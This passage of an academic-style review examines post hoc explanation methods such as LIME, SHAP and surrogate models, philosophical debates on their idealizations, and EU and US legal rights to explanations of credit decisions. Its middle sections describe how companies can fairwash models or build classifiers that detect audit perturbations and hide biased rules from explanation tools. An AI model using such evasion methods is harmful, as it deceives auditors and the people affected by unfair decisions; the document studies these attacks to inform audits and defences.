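The evidence on elimination is less direct, because Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested it. She infers that the methods don't reliably satisfy it, because attackers have hidden a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, and small changes to an input can greatly change an explanation. This is good evidence that the methods can fail, but it doesn't show how often they fail on models that weren't designed to deceive them. Her finding of widespread failure also assumes that the methods aim at minimalist idealization.

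Sullivan argues that counterfactual explanations idealize too, even though they report outputs of the target model itself. Somebody has to choose one counterfactual from many, and the choice suggests that some differences matter more than others. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant mainly because of her age, but paying off a debt would be just enough to reverse the decision. The explanation "You would have got the loan without that debt" is true and gives her something she can act on, but it hides the main reason for the refusal.

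Sullivan therefore separates explanations of a decision from advice on how to change it. An explanation only has to be right about the model, but advice also has to be right about the world, because changing one feature may change others. For example, an applicant who takes a second job to raise her income may lose the long record with a single employer that had counted in her favour. Most methods for generating such advice ignore these causal links, so Sullivan counts them as failed idealizations too. She would accept advice that omits the main reason for a decision, as long as the user knows it isn't an explanation.

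### Using several false models

One of Sullivan's remedies is to change the standard for judging explanation methods. Chemists describe molecules with two models that make incompatible assumptions, the valence bond model and the molecular orbital model, and use each for what it does well. An analyst could similarly combine LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals and expect less of each one. Combining them might also offer some protection against deliberate deception, since an attack designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP. However, an attack designed for SHAP did affect LIME, so the methods aren't independent checks on each other.

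The lines fitted earlier to the two-feature lender show why this remedy is incomplete. The KernelSHAP line and the narrowest LIME line for the approved applicant between them give all four of the lender's outputs correctly. But for someone with neither feature, one line gives 0 and the other −1, and a reader who has only the lines can't tell which is correct. Sullivan acknowledges that the remedy needs a rule for combining the models, and that several explanations at once can confuse people. She thinks it may be best suited to engineers who audit a model.

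Idealizations in science usually ignore local details to reach something general, whereas LIME distorts a model's general behaviour to describe one small part of it. Sullivan suggests that this could be a new idealization practice, which she calls "hasty generalization". She adds that researchers would have to justify the practice, since otherwise they could excuse any failure by inventing a practice that permits it.

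### Understanding as an ability

Páez doubts that surrogates are idealizations of the usual kinds. He compares the simplest ones, such as short rule lists and small trees, with toy models, the very simple models that scientists use to get an elementary grasp of something complicated. But a toy model of an economy represents the economy, as a full-scale model does, whereas a surrogate represents another model, which was built to predict outcomes and may not describe any causes in the world.

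Some idealizations in science are temporary. Physicists may leave out friction because they can't yet do the calculation with it, and they hope to restore it later. Páez points out that nobody plans to restore the detail that a surrogate omits, because the result would be the target itself. Other idealizations, as in the minimalist account, keep only the factors that truly make a difference. He argues that surrogates can't be idealizations of this kind either, because equally accurate ones can disagree about which features matter. But an analyst who can run the target can often rule out some of these surrogates.

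Páez also argues that a tree represents a neural network because somebody uses it for that purpose, not because it resembles the network. But using a tree this way doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn from it, because a developer could also offer a randomly generated tree as a model of the network. For Páez, a surrogate is valuable for what it enables people to do with the target, such as predict how a change would affect its output, repair it or even game it.

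He therefore requires that a toy surrogate approximate the target's performance reasonably well and that user studies show people can interpret it. To interpret it, a person must recognise how inputs lead to outputs and connect them with things in the real world.

The equally weighted line for the two-feature lender shows how such a test would work. A reader who knows the whole formula and the cutoff of 0.5 can correctly predict what happens to each of the four applicants if her income or payment record changes. A reader who knows only the slopes may give a low-income applicant false hope that clearing her payment record would get her approved. By Páez's standard, only the first reader understands the lender's behaviour, although both have read the same surrogate.

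The standard is stricter than it sounds because a reader's predictions must match how the target actually responds. A surrogate can therefore pass only if it is accurate about the changes people ask about. Páez accepts that the test does not show what steps the target takes.

Some of his examples don't support his case, because they aren't surrogates in the relevant sense. One is a checklist for pretrial release that uses only a defendant's age and past failures to appear in court. In a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did about as well as random forests that used 64 features. But its developers fitted it to records of what defendants did, not to a forest's outputs. It might be a good replacement for a forest, but its accuracy doesn't show that it describes one.

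In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that a scientific explanation has to be true, because otherwise the theory of phlogiston would count as an explanation of burning. Understanding, however, can rest partly on falsehoods. Páez therefore proposes in *Axe the X in XAI* to drop the word "explanation" and call the field "understandable AI". The change would avoid one misleading label, but it doesn't answer Babic and colleagues, who complained about false *understanding*.

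Another defence compares post hoc explanations with those given by human experts. *Position*, a 2024 workshop paper by Oh, cites studies in which experts' attention did not match the reasoning they reported. People still rely on experts because their judgements have proved reliable. Oh argues that scientists could accept post hoc explanations on similar terms, as true within stated limits that they have checked by experiment. He calls this "bounded factivity".

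Oh's comparison supports less than he wants. A doctor's record of correct diagnoses is a reason to trust her next diagnosis, but not to believe her account of how she reached it. Similarly, a target model's accuracy is a reason to trust its predictions, but not the surrogate's description of them. Oh also limits his defence to methods that do better than random attribution, so it doesn't cover SHAP and integrated gradients on the questions where Bilodeau and colleagues found them close to random guessing.

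### A theory of the recorded behaviour

In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) give up the claim to know a model's reasons and require more accuracy in return. They start from constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account of science. On this view, a scientist who accepts a theory believes that it agrees with everything observable, but doesn't have to believe its claims about unobservable things such as electrons.

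Müller and colleagues require a surrogate to reproduce the target's output for every case on record. If a new case contradicts the surrogate, its maintainers must revise it by a published procedure until it fits again. They must also document their choices so that outsiders can check them. The surrogate is not meant to describe the hidden rules that produce the outputs.

They tested the idea on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. Their algorithm processes one animal at a time:

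1. Record the label that the network gives it.
2. Use LIME to select up to three features that supported this label.
3. Look for a "box", a range of values for each selected feature, that contains the animal and carries the same label.
4. If there is none, stretch an existing box, add a new one, or dissolve a box with the wrong label and redistribute its cases.

If two animals have the same values for the selected features but different labels, the algorithm allows one more feature and starts again. After 4,177 animals, it had made 187 revisions and needed only 20 boxes. The small number of boxes matters more than the perfect match with the record, because a list of all 4,177 cases would also have matched perfectly. The other 3,990 animals already fitted the existing boxes when the algorithm reached them, which suggests that the surrogate had found a real pattern.

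However, much of the information the surrogate uses to classify animals may come from LIME's selection of features. The 20 boxes are spread over 16 different sets of features, so at least 12 of those sets have only one box. All the recorded animals in a box have the same label, so for those 12 sets, knowing which features LIME selected is enough to know a recorded animal's label. LIME selects the features to explain an answer the network has already given, so the surrogate can't classify a new animal without running the network first.

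The meaning of "every case on record" also depends on what the record includes. LIME ran the network on 5,000 altered versions of each animal, or about 21 million in total. Müller and colleagues keep the resulting attributions in the record, but don't require the boxes to match the 21 million outputs. Their framework allows this because its users decide what counts as an observation. An auditor could reasonably ask that the record include at least some of those outputs, since they show how the network responds to changes.

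The proposal partly answers the charge of rationalization, since a surrogate that isn't presented as an account of the target's reasons can't be a false account of them. But a doctor who wants to know those reasons still won't learn them. Even a modest use of the surrogate goes beyond past cases. For example, Müller and colleagues include a tool that shows how an animal's measurements would have to change for it to get another label. Although the surrogate matches past cases perfectly, the network may label the altered measurements differently, so the user has to run the network on them. If the labels differ, the surrogate needs another revision.

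Van Fraassen's distinction also works differently for a computer model. No one can see an electron with the naked eye, but an engineer can print out every number that an open network calculates. Müller and colleagues allow extra measurements in the record so that fewer rival surrogates fit it. Those measurements could include the network's internal values. How much of a model is observable therefore depends on how much access its owner allows.

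### Nature's code and the model's weights

Fleisher considers the objection that a surrogate's explanation might be convincing but contain no truth. He replies that scientists are in roughly the same position, because they can learn about the evolution of bats or the behaviour of subatomic particles only through models, which they judge by their predictions and other virtues.

An analyst studying an open neural network can read every weight in it, and she can delete a feature and run the network again in a fraction of a second, whereas a biologist can't rerun the evolution of bats without sexual reproduction to see whether they still share food.

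This access doesn't remove the need for simple models. Physicists have the van der Waals equation and still use the ideal gas law. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue that a complete list of a network's weights and connections, together with the input, explains a classification the way laws of nature explain an event. Páez replies that nobody can relate such a list to the features of the input, which seems right for any large network.

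Páez also claims that nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings would give equally accurate models. This objection is much weaker, because an engineer who has the network can read its weights from a file, even if it is impossible to work them out from the training data.

A surrogate for an open network should meet a higher standard than many scientific models. Biologists have to rely on indirect evidence that their assumptions about bats are harmless, but an analyst can test a surrogate's zero weight directly on the network, at least for the combinations of features that matter most to her user. If she publishes the zero without testing it, she can't excuse this by saying that she had no way to check.

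The comparison with science is closer when a company keeps its model secret. An auditor who can submit her own cases is like an experimenter, while the reporters who had only a file of COMPAS scores were more like astronomers, who can observe but not intervene. But a company can replace its model without notice or give auditors different answers from the ones it gives customers, problems that physicists don't face when they study a gas.

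Even with an open network, users of a surrogate often don't know when it becomes too inaccurate to use. An engineer knows to stop using the ideal gas law at high pressure because a better equation shows how large its error becomes. A LIME chart usually comes with no such limit, though the analyst who made it could have looked for one by running the target on cases further and further from the original.

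## Explanations in contested decisions

An engineer debugging her own model wants a true account of it, but a lender that has refused an applicant may prefer an account the applicant can't contest. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the first setting cooperative and the second adversarial. Their examples of adversarial settings include loan applications, university admissions and bail decisions. The party giving the explanation in these settings has usually also built the model, so it controls both. Experiments published in 2019 had already shown what a party with that control could do.

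### Picking the surrogate that looks fairest

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagine a company that expects an audit and looks for a readable surrogate that seems fairer than its model. "Fairwashing" is their word for promoting the false belief that a model respects ethical values. Their algorithm adapts CORELS, the method for learning rule lists, and looks for the list that minimizes

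$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement with the target} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

Unfairness here is the gap between two groups in how often they get a positive prediction, and $\beta$ sets how much that gap matters.

The targets were two random forests, one predicting from American census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 and the other predicting whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. The researchers generated 50 rule lists for each of 12 settings, kept those that were at most half as unfair as the forest, and picked the one with the highest fidelity.

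| Target predicts | Groups compared | Target's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Men and women | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| Reoffending | White defendants and others | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The second surrogate is a poor copy because its predictions differ from the forest's for about one defendant in four. The first might satisfy an auditor who asked only for the agreement rate, but an auditing tool ranked gender second among the features that mattered in the income forest and last among those that mattered in the surrogate.

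A surrogate can look fairer than the forest it explains only if the two disagree about some people, because a surrogate that matched every prediction would have the same gap between groups in positive predictions. An auditor who has the forest's decisions can therefore ignore the surrogate and count the forest's positive predictions in each group.

Aïvodji and colleagues also tried explaining one decision at a time. They counted a surrogate as faithful if it gave the same answer as the forest for the person who had complained. For each rejected woman they tested in the income data, they found a rule list that matched the forest's decision and showed no gap between men and women with similar records. This is not very surprising, because a rule that rejected everyone with a similar record would meet both conditions, but it shows that agreement on a single case is very weak evidence that an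 explanation is true.

In the 2019 experiments, fidelity was slightly lower for people outside the group that had demanded an explanation, which might have helped an auditor detect the fairwashing. However, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that fairwashed surrogates could also rationalize a model's later decisions and even transfer to other models. They propose measuring the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates. If that range is wide, a single fair-looking surrogate from a company is very weak evidence that the company's model is fair.

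### Leaving race out of the explanation

A surrogate can mislead people even if it changes few predictions. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model whose if-then rules used race and gender, which the students wanted left out, and ignored the two features they wanted included. They fitted three surrogates to its outputs, controlling which features each could mention. Finally, they showed each of 41 students either the model's own rules or one of the surrogates, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

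| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| First surrogate | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second surrogate | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third surrogate | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

The surrogates had almost the same fidelity, so fidelity can't explain the differences in trust. The students' written reasons confirm that they were mostly looking for race and gender. Each group had only about ten people, and the 9.1% is probably a single student, but the difference between one in ten and nearly nine in ten is too large to be due to chance.

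The third surrogate left out race but still made nearly the same decisions as the model, because other features in the data are correlated with race. If a racial group makes up half of the defendants, a surrogate with 98.2% fidelity can differ from the model by at most 3.6 percentage points in how often it rates members of that group as risky. A student who ran the surrogate's rules on real defendants could therefore have seen how the model treated each group. But the students only read the rules, as most recipients of an explanation would.

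All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but it doesn't seem to have helped. Six other students used a tool that let them ask for further explanations, for example of how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to be sure, but the result suggests that letting recipients choose the question helps.

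### Models that behave differently on altered inputs

In both of these experiments, the explainer chose a convenient surrogate for an unchanged model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, instead changed the model and kept the explanation methods the same. LIME and KernelSHAP alter a person's features to see how the output changes, and many of the resulting combinations don't look like any real person. A model can therefore use a biased rule for realistic cases and a harmless one for the artificial cases these methods create.

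Slack and colleagues tested this on data about defendants, loan applicants and American communities. Their biased classifiers used only race or gender. After the change, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first in 91% to 100% of test cases, depending on the data. SHAP did so in 84% to 100% of cases, though this fell to about 70% when the harmless rule used two features. Changing LIME's kernel width did not reveal the bias.

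The models built to fool LIME still made the same decisions as the biased rule on every test case. Those built to fool SHAP matched the rule in only 75% to 91% of cases, so hiding the bias from SHAP also reduced the discrimination somewhat. In either case, an auditor with records of real decisions would have noticed the discrimination quickly, because one group would have received nearly all the bad outcomes.

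Auditors can't always avoid unrealistic inputs, however. If race and postcode nearly always go together among real applicants, an auditor who wants to know which one a model uses has to submit some unusual combinations. A dishonest company can most safely change the model's behaviour on those inputs.

Researchers are still working on defences. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes one for LIME and SHAP, using the COMPAS results of Slack and colleagues as its reference point. Such a defence may expose a known way of disguising a model, but it can't help when a company misleads people without disguising its model. The 2026 stroke-trial audit by Liu and Yang has a different limit, because it did not include flawed models designed to behave well during an audit.

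### The explainer's free choices

Bordt and colleagues argue that a company can choose the explanation that suits it without any of these tricks, because a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision and the company has to choose among many plausible explanations. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and a false explanation doesn't help them do any of these.

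They identify four things that the company controls: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model, and the reference data that some methods need. LIME's kernel width is one such setting. Their examples show how much room these choices leave:

- In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they could find more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.
- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but could get quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed.
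- Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model of credit risk also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.
- In a toy dataset with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

The two-feature lender can also choose the comparison behind its explanation. A refused applicant's late payments count against her if the lender compares her with all four possible applicants, but they get a Shapley value of 0 if it compares her with someone who has neither feature. A lender that doesn't want to discuss its policy on late payments can choose the second comparison and still calculate the Shapley values correctly.

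*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or if she had earned twice as much. Both statements may be true of the model, but only the first would help her in court.

Anyone who can run a complicated model can find out whether a particular applicant would get the loan if her income were doubled. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that nothing definite is true of such a model. Their argument is much stronger against attributions, which depend on someone's choice of comparison. It is also strong when a company chooses which true statements to disclose, since checking each statement doesn't reveal what the company left out.

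### Fixed procedures, queries and audits

One remedy would be for a regulator to prescribe the method, its settings and the reference data before any dispute arises. This would stop a lender from trying six methods and reporting the most flattering result. The company would still control the shape of the model, though, and Bordt and colleagues doubt that an examiner could object to one accurate network on the grounds that another, equally accurate one would have received a different explanation. A dishonest company could also learn from the prescribed method exactly which inputs its model has to handle well.

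Another remedy is to let an independent examiner query the model. Bordt and colleagues reply that the examiner then no longer needs the company's explanations, because she can measure directly how the model treats different groups, using data she chooses. This seems right for an examiner looking for discrimination across thousands of cases. But the applicant usually has no such access and still needs some explanation of her own case. If the company has to give her a specific claim, such as "with a clean record you would have been approved", the examiner can check it with one query, and the company risks getting caught if the claim is false.

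The examiner also has to be able to query the model that the company actually uses. They can check this by submitting the details of past customers and comparing the outputs with the decisions those customers received. Bordt and colleagues mention a weaker form of access, in which the people affected pool their decisions and explanations. Together they could discover a pattern that no one could see alone, but they couldn't test combinations of features that nobody in the group had.

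In a full audit, the examiner also sees the source code and the training data. She can find out whether the company has tampered with the explanation method or built a model like those of Slack and colleagues. Bordt and colleagues concede that this access allows powerful tests, but she still has no standard for deciding which of two honest attributions is correct.

They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The bail experiment offers a little evidence for their view, since nearly all the students rejected the model when they saw its own rules.

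### The EU's data protection law

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues described the right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as still unsettled. The word "explanation" appears in a recital, which is part of the non-binding preamble. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Bordt and colleagues expected that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) would eventually have to decide what this requires.

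It did so in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary, her credit score was good, so the refusal was hard to understand even for someone who knew the score.

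The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an unofficial summary of the judgment, states that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the company used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because an explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes nearly the same standard from paragraph 66 of the judgment.

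The ruling does not settle whether a company may use a surrogate, so what follows is interpretation. A surrogate could help the company explain how different data would have changed the decision. The company can use it to search for changes that would reverse the decision, then confirm them on the model that made it. A surrogate could also serve as a short description of how that model behaves for people like the person contesting the decision, as long as the company has checked the description against the model too. Handing over a network's weights would not meet the requirement that an explanation be intelligible, so companies with complex models will need to simplify in some way.

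The words "actually applied" are harder to satisfy. A surrogate fitted only to outputs may include data that the model never used, because they correlate with data it did use. Even a surrogate that matches every output can make this mistake. If the lender's program stops when it finds a low income, it never checks that applicant's payment record, but a surrogate might still report that late payments counted against her. That report would be false on a natural reading of "which of her data the company used". A court might accept it if it took "use" to mean only that the records of such applicants can affect the output, but this reading seems strained when the program skipped her record.

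Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. This gives an outsider a chance to compare the explanation with the procedure, though the press release doesn't say that the outsider may run the model. National law can't impose a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets. The following month, the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about the judgment.

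### Article 86 of the AI Act

Bordt and colleagues concluded that a draft of the EU's AI Act created no general duty to explain. Article 86 of the final Act includes a narrower right to an explanation. It covers decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

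A surrogate can't describe the system's role in the procedure, because a copy of the model contains no information about how the organisation uses the score, such as whether a clerk ever overrules it. A surrogate could help to explain the "main elements of the decision", for which an accurate account of the features that made the difference might be enough. But if the clerk also considered a letter from the applicant's employer, an explanation of the model alone would omit part of the decision.

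The Act's original timetable made Article 86 applicable on 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for others. Article 86 is in a section on remedies, in a different chapter from those duties, so one could argue that it kept its original date. But it protects people only against systems the Act classifies as high-risk, so a lender could reply that the right has no practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. A cautious applicant would assume that she can rely on it only from December 2027.

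### The American credit rule

American law required lenders to give reasons long before machine learning became common. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must be ready to state the specific principal reasons. It can't just tell the applicant that her score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and that a lender using a credit score may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason.

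The commentary leaves the choice of method open, and gives two examples for scoring systems that award points for each factor. A lender can report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Or it can compare her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 90:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
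|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment record | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Years in current job | 15 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 85 | 91 |

The first method gives her payment record, on which she is 15 points short, as the main reason for the refusal. The second gives her income, on which she is 20 points short. The commentary accepts both answers. When a score is a sum of points, these shortfalls are Shapley values with the sign reversed, and choosing between the two averages means choosing the background. The official guidance therefore allows some of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues, and a lender can benefit from it without using machine learning.

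Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of the two examples. A lender with a boosted-tree model could argue that SHAP meets this condition. That interpretation is hard to test because such a model doesn't award separate points for each factor.

A surrogate could satisfy the rule if it uses only the model's own inputs and the lender checks on the model itself that the reported factors made the difference. It would fail if it named a factor the model ignores, or if a limit on its size made it drop a principal reason. The program that stops at a low income would again cause trouble, because it never considered the refused applicant's payment record. The words "actually considered" rule out less for a neural network, since every input enters the calculation for every applicant, so the dispute would mostly be about which factors were principal.

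The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once gave lenders more specific guidance. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau concluded that lenders had to state their reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons. In a footnote, it warned that post hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation.

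The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025 through *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and its *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed the circular as withdrawn in June 2026. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that it should withdraw even lawful guidance and reinstate it only if this was necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal therefore didn't depend on a finding that the circular had misread the law. It also left Regulation B and its commentary in place, so a lender that uses a surrogate to explain why it refused an applicant still needs some way to check those reasons against the model used to make the decision.
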